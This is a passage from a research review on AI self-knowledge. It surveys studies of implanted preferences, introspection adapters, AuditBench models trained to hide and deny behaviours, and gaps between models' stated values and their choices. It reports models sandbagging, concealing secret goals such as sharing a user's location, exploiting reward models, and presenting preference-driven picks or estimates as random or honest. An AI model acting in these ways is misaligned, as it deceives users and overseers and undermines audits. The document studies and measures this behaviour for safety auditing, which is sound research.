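The models in the top row had not seen the agents' choices, and common sense was almost no help to them, as one would expect when an agent is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The fine-tuned models therefore had information about their new preferences that they could put into numbers. Their reports were far from exact, but some of the mismatch is measurement noise, because the researchers estimated the weights used for each agent from only 50 choices.

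For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Neither round of training included correct reports for the agents used in its test, so the training must have improved how the models report. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80.

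The last two rows concern 100 agents that had not appeared in any training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these agents, the models had to use the preferences they already attributed to such a person, which the researchers call native. Training on accurate reports about the implanted preferences also made reports about native ones more accurate. This matters for the question of values because nobody had planned the native preferences. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the implanted case, because a model that assumes most people want cheap cereal could choose the cheap one and report that price matters without using any knowledge of itself. The training may have taught the models to state such assumptions more consistently.

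Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might also have made the models tend to give matching reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the models may be retrieving stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they make it. A stored fact would be just as useful for learning what a model prefers, as long as it stays correct.

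### How small a change is enough

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked how little of a model has to change before the model describes a new behaviour. They used risky economic choices, computer code with security holes, and a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word without saying it first.

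They trained the models with low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that researchers train while leaving the model's own numbers alone. A model consists of a stack of layers, and part of a layer's work is to multiply its input *x* by a large table of numbers *W*. The smallest possible adapter, called rank 1, consists of one row *A* and one column *B*, and changes the layer's output to

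*Wx* + α(*A* · *x*)*B*,

where α is a fixed scaling factor. Since *A* · *x* is a single number, the adapter can only push the output along the direction *B*, by an amount that depends on the input. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, and the adapter contains 8,000.

With one such adapter on one layer, the models gave answers that fitted the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, 66% for the secret word "ring" and 56% for "spring". Much larger adapters on every layer scored 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%. The small adapter's figures are slightly high because they come from whichever layer worked best in each setting. Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, which shifts the model's activations in the same way for every input. They trained the vector on examples of the behaviour, and it produced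 matching self-descriptions about as often as the adapter did.

The effect stayed within its domain. The directions for risky choices and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and removing what they shared from one of them hardly changed the self-descriptions. When the researchers used the risk vectors on questions about code, only 18–22% of answers fitted the code behaviour. When they used the code vectors on questions about risk, 10–11% fitted the risk behaviour. So there is no sign that training switches on a general ability to describe oneself.

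A simple change to the model could produce many of these answers without self-knowledge. One test question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Any change that draws the model towards risk when it chooses between bets might also draw it towards the word "risk" here. The answer would still be true, and the behaviour and the description would have the same cause. This explanation doesn't fit the results of Plunkett and colleagues very well, because the same change would have to produce five different weights for each of 100 agents.

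### Not knowing and not saying

A model may fail to report an implanted behaviour because it never learned to describe it, or because its training led it to deny a behaviour it can describe. These problems need different remedies, but a denial looks the same in both cases.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can fail to know their own preferences. It repeated the experiment with invented agents on Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of every size learned to choose as the agents would, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters even tended somewhat toward the opposite of their choices. These failures are very unlikely to be concealment, because a model has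 no obvious reason to hide an invented agent's preferences about things like ceilings.

In the largest model, accurate reports came much later than the behaviour. At one point in training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the agents' true weights, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had added no examples of reporting in between. The moderate accuracy that Plunkett and colleagues found might therefore partly reflect when they stopped training.

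Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer for the later layers that produce descriptions to use it. When they trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model could not report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were markedly more accurate, even though training could adjust fewer parameters. This suggests that information can guide a model's choices without being available when the model describes itself.

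Models also rarely report other implanted behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models tendencies such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or downplaying fire risks. They did not train the models to deny anything, yet the models described their tendencies in fewer than 10% of answers, and a model with 14 billion parameters did no better than one with 0.6 billion. Concealment is harder to rule out here than with Macbeth's ceilings, because ordinary assistant training may discourage a model from calling itself harmful.

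Some researchers deliberately train models to deny their behaviour, so these models' denials are weak evidence of what they know. AuditBench, for example, is a collection of 56 models for testing methods of finding hidden behaviour. It covers 14 behaviours, including opposing AI regulation and giving flattering feedback to anyone who seems to work at Anthropic. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways and combined each way with two kinds of training not to confess to it.

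A model trained to hide something may not know that it has anything to hide. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of models built to hide something. For most of them, it found little evidence that the model holds the belief it is supposed to be hiding. The makers of three families, including AuditBench, had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models, which underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

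Many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney and colleagues found that Llama's statements about itself are unreliable even without an implanted behaviour. They asked the unmodified model 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. It falsely confessed on four, including to having a hidden objective. It also falsely confessed on three of 11 questions about sandbagging, while Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models made no errors. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours it did not have, it falsely confessed 17.5–20% of the time, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

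The researchers also put the first set of questions to another version of Llama, whose makers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Eleven of the questions concerned this objective, and it answered three truthfully. The unmodified Llama gets four right if its answers are scored as though it had the same objective. Both models said they had a hidden objective, so that answer was no evidence of one. The two models' answers differed in the way an auditor would hope on only one question. The modified model said it would exploit a new flaw if someone told it about one, and the original said it would not.

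Training against disclosure could explain the modified model's denials, but not the original model's false confessions. Llama 3.3 70B is also weak by current standards. Cooney and colleagues cite a capability index that ranks it below a Qwen reasoning model with 2 billion parameters. Results that depend on Llama may therefore underestimate how well newer models describe themselves.

One way to show that a model knows something it denies knowing is to find it using that information elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models on two Qwen reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One of the 13 treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that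 it knew but should deny knowing, and then did so. Others underperform on mathematics questions in English. On average, they reasoned about underperforming in 94% of mathematics questions of a kind not in their training.

Even with such models, no outside test yet reliably distinguishes lying from ignorance. Three lie detectors that use a model's internal activity or answer probabilities had median accuracies of 81–85% on models prompted to lie. They scored 50–65% on the 13 trained models, where guessing would score 50%. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 82%, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

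### Training that draws out reports

If a model knows something and denies it, training it to be honest should help. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. None of the conversations mentioned objectives.

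Li and colleagues tested the original GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned model on long tasks with a second goal that the instructions told them to keep secret. For example, one task was to book travel for conference visitors but use only one expensive airline, and another was to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside address. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original model never admitted it. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases without a secret goal. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the goal's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

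Another experiment suggests that this training affects honesty more than self-knowledge. Li and colleagues used hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer and so presumably believed it. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained the model to call those answers false, which was accurate but contrary to what it believed, and much of it came back when they trained the model to call them true. The model seems to have learned to say what it believes, which would not help it describe its own behaviour if it has no belief about that behaviour.

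In these tasks, the model could read its secret goal in the prompt. Li and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to goals learned in training, because a model might pursue such a goal without being able to describe it. The fine-tuned model may also have been open about its goal partly because it was less obedient to the system's instructions. When those conflicted with the user's, it followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%, although the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.

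Shenoy and colleagues made 682 modified copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a known behaviour. They trained a single introspection adapter on many copies at once, so that each copy described its own behaviour when asked. A further round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new version of Llama and ask the same questions.

On AuditBench, an automated investigator that could question each model and use the adapter made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for investigators with the next-best tool. In 50 of the 56 cases, the model with the adapter gave a correct description at least once. That is impressive for models trained not to confess, but an auditor also has to pick out the correct description from the wrong ones.

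Many of the reports were wrong. Sandbagging of some kind appeared in 33.0% of the reports from two models that sandbag and 15.8% of those from AuditBench models that don't. If one model in ten sandbags, a single report of sandbagging raises the probability that a model sandbags only from 10% to about 19%. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these two models reliably, so even a weak signal was progress. But when Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training that Llama did not have.

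Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each model they wanted to audit. Their method, SAR, needs the data used to fine-tune that model, but no collection of other models with known behaviours. It starts from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads. For a given layer, let *h*(*P*) be the activations on a prompt from the fine-tuning data and *h*(*N*) those on an ordinary prompt. The behaviour direction is the average difference over *n* pairs of prompts:

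*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(*Pᵢ*) − *h*(*Nᵢ*)].

Kutsyk and Zieliński then train the adapter to keep the activations partly aligned with *v* while the model answers general questions about itself. Alignment alone can make the model perform the behaviour, for example by answering in French, so a second part of the training keeps it describing the behaviour in ordinary English.

They compared SAR with Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, collected five answers to each question, and counted a hit if at least one answer described the right behaviour. For the version with nothing hidden, the right description was its habit of giving thorough answers. SAR averaged 66% and the adapter 39%. This scoring is generous, because a model whose answers each independently had a 20% chance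 of being right would be expected to score 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

The introspection adapter's scores varied widely between models. It scored 100% on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies when the prompt contains some French, and 0% on a model that switches entirely to French after a trigger. Nearly every answer about the second model confidently described an invented behaviour. Across all eight models, such inventions made up 59% of the introspection adapter's answers and 29% of SAR's. Human raters found a smaller gap, with 1.3 to 1.7 times as many inventions from the introspection adapter as from SAR. Answers from both methods often described the right behaviour but with a made-up trigger.

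### What the adapters read

These adapters would be better evidence about self-knowledge if they only helped a model report information it already had about itself. They could instead be translating traces that training left in the network into descriptions the model would never have produced by itself.

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In tests on Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Even one fixed vector, the same for every model, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. An adapter or vector this small can't contain descriptions of many different behaviours, so the details must come from the modified model, in a form already close to words. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection.

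The errors fit better with the idea that the introspection adapter acts as an outside reader of the model. For the model that inserts French phrases, Kutsyk and Zieliński kept the behaviour and changed only the settings used to implant it, and the adapter's score fell from 100% to 10%. These settings would probably matter less if the adapter only made the model willing to talk. When Shenoy and colleagues included a category of harmless behaviours in the adapter's training, correct reports of certain harmful AuditBench behaviours fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because this biased the adapter towards reporting harmless ones.

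SAR gives the model more outside help, since the researchers find the behaviour direction and train the adapter to activate it. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to five stages in the training of the model that switches to French. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report before the model had clearly learned the behaviour, and more than half did afterwards. SAR therefore responds to what the model has learned and doesn't simply repeat the fine-tuning data, although the same would be true of an outside reader of the model's activations.

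The usual test for privileged access could settle this if a second model received the same internal information and training, but Shenoy and colleagues leave that to future work. Until someone runs such a test, success with an adapter shows that a description can be recovered from the network, and the model's answers without an adapter are the better measure of what it can say about itself. For an auditor who only wants to find the behaviour, this distinction matters less than how often the reports are false.

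### Values that nobody planned

Developers most want to know about values they did not intend to create. Implanted behaviours are an imperfect substitute because researchers usually teach them through many examples of the same narrow tendency. A value that emerges from ordinary training may not come from any such set of examples, and no one has a correct description of it to grade the model's answer against.

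Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, a side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in GPT-4.1 models and then reversed it with further training. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than both the original and the repaired models did. Their ratings followed a broad change that the training examples did not spell out. The ratings might also be a symptom of that change, since a model that gives more harmful answers in general may give a harmful-sounding answer about itself.

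SAR's reports also went beyond the training examples. One model had learned to give false answers to trivia questions and, under certain instructions, also gave false answers to other kinds of question. According to an automated judge, 420 of its 500 SAR reports described a general tendency to say false things. Some reports did describe this tendency, but the count is probably much too high, because human raters agreed with only about 30% of such judgements across the three models with side effects of this kind.

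It seems harder to get a model to report behaviour that it had before the adapter was trained. For two AuditBench behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues found that 22% and 26% of reports mentioned the behaviour when the model acquired it after they had trained the adapter, compared with 8% and 10% when the model already had it. A developer looking for unplanned values in a new model faces the second case, because it has no earlier version without those values on which to train the adapter. The developer could instead fine-tune the model on records of its own behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar found that this also changes the behaviour the model is supposed to describe.

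A model may also report its habits without the goal that connects them. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to a model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models. The model had 52 known habits that reward models tend to score highly. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. It had never practised one of the 16 in training and had apparently generalised it from the others. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. The researchers could see that the goal was missing because they had a record of what the training was meant to produce. Developers have no such record for an unplanned value, so they could mistake an accurate list of habits for a complete account.

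## Whether stated values match what models do

Researchers can compare what a model says it favours with what it chooses or does, even without a correct description of its unplanned values.

### From answers to a ranking

The quickest way to ask a model about its preferences is to have it rate each option, such as how much it would enjoy a hike on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers can also ask it to rank all the options in one reply, or to choose between two at a time. Pairwise choices take many more queries, but they let researchers check whether the model's answers are consistent.

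To turn pairwise answers into a ranking, many researchers fit scores with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If options *i* and *j* have scores *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ*, the predicted chance that the model picks *i* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400)).

Suppose a model picks option A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. Both are odds of 3 to 1, which means a gap of 191 points between the two options' scores. A then scores 382 points above C, so the model should pick A over C 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. If it usually picks C instead, its preferences are circular and no set of scores can fit them.

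Zhou and Ackerman used Thurstone's model, an older method from psychology in which the appeal of each option varies randomly around an average *u*. The chance of picking *i* over *j* is Φ((*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)), where σ measures how much an option's appeal varies and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They fitted it separately for each of seven AI models on each of four topics. The worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9% of the choices left out of the fitting.

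An orderly ranking may still be only a pattern in how a model answers questions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a choice in an imaginary dilemma doesn't reveal a preference, because the model faces no consequences. Most researchers use "revealed preference" more loosely, for any choice in a concrete situation. By the stricter standard, many comparisons of stated and revealed values only compare two kinds of statement.

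### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, first checked whether the way they asked affected the models' rankings. Each of their five models ranked 36 of the 72 entities in a single reply, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those from pairwise questions.

In separate conversations, researchers asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. Scores fitted to this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference scores. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The match is very close, but the questions are also similar, and whatever makes a model say it prefers an entity is likely to make it recommend that entity too. In the pairwise prompt, the researchers also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models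 to use their own preferences.

Refusals are stronger evidence that the preferences affect behaviour, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers repeated each request for advice up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when a request involved entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, depending on how much they liked the entities. They said donating was a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals about their favourite quarter of the entities and 51–61% of refusals about their least favourite quarter.

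The link was much weaker when the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a reading test, and told them that a correct answer would let the user donate prize money to a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. The gain was under one percentage point, about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427 for the model with the clearest effect. On tasks that required tools, such as web research and computer security puzzles, preferences had no detectable effect on any model's performance, though the researchers tested only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

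Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when a high-ranked outcome was at stake, and they tested several simple explanations. The models could write better, since a plain request for effort improved their texts. Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the outcomes were too trivial, but a larger gap between two outcomes in a model's ranking made no difference, and models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. Only harmful causes had an effect. Texts written for a cause that almost any assistant would reject won 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause.

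Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for weak effects of this kind. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences when the model is working for a user. If so, the preferences could matter more in situations that this training doesn't cover. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that affect the model's answers about an entity and little else.

Preferences can affect supposedly random choices as well as advice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities. In a new conversation, a user asked the model to settle an argument among friends by picking one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When given a tool that showed the exact time, it could have picked fairly, for example by deciding in advance to take the first option if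 the last digit was even. But it often checked the time first and made up the rule afterwards, and the correlation was still 0.53. A coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for this, reduced the correlation to 0.14.

The ratings may partly reflect the model's estimate of what would be good for the user. GPT-5.5's ratings of the user's welfare predicted its picks almost as well (correlation 0.80), and neither kind of rating fully accounted for the other.

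The models' ratings predicted their picks, but the models usually presented those picks as random. Betley and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was under 40 million and to a bad one otherwise. The model began at 54 million and worked down to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A model can therefore report its preferences accurately and still be wrong, or untruthful, about whether they influenced an answer.

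In an exploratory test of effort, Betley and colleagues told models to send money with a tool that always returned an error. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others. This doesn't directly contradict Zhou and Ackerman, since a model could persist longer for one recipient and still write equally good essays for both. But it means their result shouldn't be extended to every kind of effort.

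### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

Models do worse when researchers ask about abstract values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, which Mahajan and colleagues later adapted. Its 16 values, which include truthfulness, privacy and care, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Chiu and colleagues used 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more to get stated rankings for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They got the revealed rankings from the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Whichever action the model chooses counts as a win for the values behind that action.

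The correlation between the values each model said it prioritized and the values it prioritized when choosing was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative about the models' choices rather than the reverse of them. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing.

Unclear terms don't seem to explain this, because adding definitions to the questions hardly changed the stated rankings. The choices were also more consistent than the statements. Claude's choices scored 0.76 across five kinds of setting and its statements scored 0.55 across five wordings, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.69 for choices and 0.63 for statements. This suggests that the models have priorities in these dilemmas that their statements don't reflect.

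But the dilemmas also contain details that the abstract questions leave out. Chiu and colleagues note that breaching privacy is illegal in many countries and that developers may have paid special attention to it. A model that refuses to leak a patient's records might be following a rule about records, without ranking privacy above care in general. In addition, another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled which values each action served, although human raters mostly agreed with a sample of its labels.

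The results also depend on which answers the test allows. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions, models gave one of them between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers built the rankings from the remaining answers, which presumably reflect clearer preferences. That would explain why allowing these answers raised the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B so much. The rankings of more capable models also tended to match their choices better (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but this trend was absent when models always had to pick a side. Whether self-knowledge of values improves with capability may therefore depend on whether the test allows these answers.

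Mahajan and colleagues also added each model's stated ranking to its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. This often made the models' choices match the ranking less closely, and did so for every Claude model they tested. If the ranking had captured how a model resolves such conflicts, reminding the model of it should have done little harm.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in the United States. They then had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Their score for how well statements and actions aligned, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action conflicted in only 15% of cases, but its score was still low, mainly because it rarely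 rejected a value and was inconsistent when it did.

Some comparisons between stated values and behavior use pairs of questions that needn't have the same answer. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then told them to play Peter and choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose Veronica. Other pairs match more closely. One asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then has the model control a car that can swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one person, or two in another version. Gu and colleagues think details like these lead models to apply a different principle. On average, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle changed by 37 percentage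 points between the general question and the concrete cases.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that both groups showed only limited agreement between the values they endorsed and the values they expressed in concrete decisions.

### Weights inferred from decisions

A more precise test is to ask a model how it weighs particular costs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical cases in which a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They asked separately how likely the illness was. If that probability is *p*, the expected costs of the three actions are

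(1 − *p*) · *c*(false alarm), *p* · *c*(missed illness) and *c*(deferral).

Suppose that the probability of illness, *p*, is 0.2 and the model acts as if the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 3 for a missed illness and 0.7 for deferring. The expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 0.6 for ruling it out and 0.7 for deferring, so the model rules it out. If the model's stated loss for a missed illness is 10 and its other stated losses are the same, the expected loss for ruling out the illness becomes 2. Anyone using the stated losses would then wrongly predict that the model will defer.

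Yamin and colleagues found the weights that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness. They also asked each model to state its own weights, once in general and once for particular cases. The table shows the share of decisions that each set of weights predicted correctly.

| Model | Stated weights, general | Stated weights, per case | Weights fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
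| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Random guessing among the three actions would be right 33% of the time, so the general weights that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than chance. All the models exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted weights have an unfair advantage if Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions used to fit them, as they seem to have done. But only the ratios between the three weights matter, so the fit had little room to adapt to individual cases. Some models deferred almost every time in certain settings, which makes their decisions easy to predict.

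The fitted weights also changed with the prompt. When the prompt included the probability of illness, even if that was the model's own earlier estimate, the models deferred less, as though they now considered deferring worse. The weights therefore describe how a model decides with one prompt format, and the model may not have a fixed view of how bad deferring is.

In games with several players, poor planning can look like a preference. A model that takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish, or it may have failed to foresee that the resource would run out. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates preferences together with faults such as short-sightedness and a habit of repeating the last move. It uses three games in which players weigh their own payoff against other players'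 payoffs, equality and the environment. Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics did not consistently predict them. The models' behaviour therefore had some regularity that established tests missed, even though many such tests also offer choices.

Wang and colleagues made the consequences more real by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models' preference for shorter versions of a task was stronger for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they liked explaining concepts much more than recommending products. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some of these preferences have no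 obvious source in the goals of training, so they are good examples of values that nobody planned. The experiment did not test whether the models could describe their preferences.

### Confidence about values

For values, the nearest equivalent of confidence stated in advance is to ask how sure a model is of a value judgment and see whether it gives the same answer again. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models rated how much they resembled the people in 40 short portraits and chose between two actions in 1,613 scenarios. They answered each item ten times and gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer.

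If the models knew which of their judgments were firm, they should have been more confident in answers that stayed the same. The correlations between confidence and consistency ranged from −0.36 (Llama-3-8B on the portraits) to 0.30 (the same model on the choice of action), and most were close to zero. On this evidence, the models' confidence was a very poor guide to how stable their judgments were. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested on coding tasks could rank the tasks better than chance, but those models were much larger, so the contrast may be due more to size than to values.

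Consistency is also a poor measure of accuracy. Mistral-7B answered each portrait the same way all ten times, but after small changes to the prompt, such as spelling mistakes, only about 21% of its answers matched the originals. A model can also give the same answer reliably and still act against it. To match the coding experiments more closely, researchers could ask a model how likely it is to put honesty first in a particular dilemma, then present that dilemma many times in new conversations.

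### Three readings of a gap

When a model's stated values don't match its choices, it may have stable values and describe them wrongly. It may also have no stable values, in which case no description could be right. Or asking a model about its values and observing its choices may measure different things, in which case both results could be accurate.

If a model misdescribes its values, its choices should follow a pattern that carries over to new situations but differs from what it says. The medical decisions fit this best, since the fitted weights did much better than the stated ones for three of the four set-ups. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' reports about themselves are skewed in a flattering direction, which random instability wouldn't cause. If training a model to report other preferences accurately, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, also made its reports of ordinary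 values match its choices, the model must have had something stable to report.

If models have no stable values, a ranking fitted in one setting should fail in the next, and small changes in wording should reverse their choices. The shifting penalty for deferral and the frequent answers of "depends" suggest that values are unstable, but "depends" can also be the right answer. Someone with stable values may put privacy first with medical records and safety first with threats of violence. Researchers could ask a model what its answer depends on, vary that factor, and check whether its choices change as it predicted.

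If the tests measure different things, the gap should shrink when both use the same options in the same circumstances. The close match between preferences and donation advice is consistent with this, as is the rise in the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B. To check this properly, researchers would ask a model to predict its choices in the same dilemmas they later give it. They would also need to repeat each dilemma to find the noise ceiling.

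| Result of the experiment | Model misdescribes its values | No stable values | Tests measure different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in one setting predict choices in another | Yes | No | Yes, where the same value is at stake |
| Model correctly predicts its choices in the same dilemmas | No | Not reliably | Yes |
| Training on accurate reports about other values closes the gap | Probably | No | Not if the tests stay the same |

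The explanation for a gap between stated values and behavior can differ from one value to another within the same model. For abstract values such as privacy, the answer format affects the results, so a mismatch between tests is hard to rule out. For the medical costs, misdescription seems more likely, because Yamin and colleagues asked about the same decisions they observed. The task choices that Wang and colleagues recorded would be good to study next, since they are orderly and have consequences. Researchers would only need to ask the models beforehand which tasks they would choose.

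## Capabilities and behaviour scored in one experiment

The experiments on coding tasks and on stated values used different models, questions and scores, so comparing their results can't show which kind of self-report is more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar measured both kinds in the same way. They ran nine evaluations, one of capability and eight of behaviour, and compared fifteen methods of predicting the results. They tested six small to mid-sized models and three stronger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the stronger three both with and without reasoning, giving twelve entries in total.

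### From one school subject to a score

In the sycophancy evaluation, each MMLU subject is a separate condition with its own rate, based on 20 questions. If a model gets 16 questions right at first and gives up four of those answers when the simulated user objects, its rate for that subject is 25%.

Four methods were used to predict this rate for Llama 3.3 70B. The first prompt described the situation and asked Llama in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. Llama answered 0. The second asked the same question about a capable AI assistant, and Llama again answered 0. The third method showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections, asked it to predict its reaction to each, and averaged the predictions. The fourth didn't ask Llama anything and averaged the rates that Blandfort and Pawar had measured for the other models in that subject.

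The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the 23 subjects kept for the final test. Llama's direct answer was 0% for every subject, which counts as a correlation of zero. The correlation was 0.20 for its predictions from the exact questions and 0.37 for the average of the other models' rates.

The capability evaluation uses the same questions and counts correct answers. The reward hacking evaluation turns MMLU questions into an exam that gives the most points for an option the model believes is wrong, and counts how often the model picks that option. In four of the other evaluations, the model acts as an agent over many steps, for example handling customer service for an airline when a customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid. The table gives the average correlations for four of the methods. "With items" means that the model saw the test material.

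| Evaluation | Direct question about itself | With items, about itself | With items, about AI agents in general | Other models' measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (capability) | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving up correct answers (sycophancy) | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Choosing points over the right answer (reward hacking) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Treating applicants differently by age, gender or race (DiscrimEval) | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
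| Lying when instructions push for it (MASK) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure (PropensityBench) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Breaking the airline's rules (τ²-bench) | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
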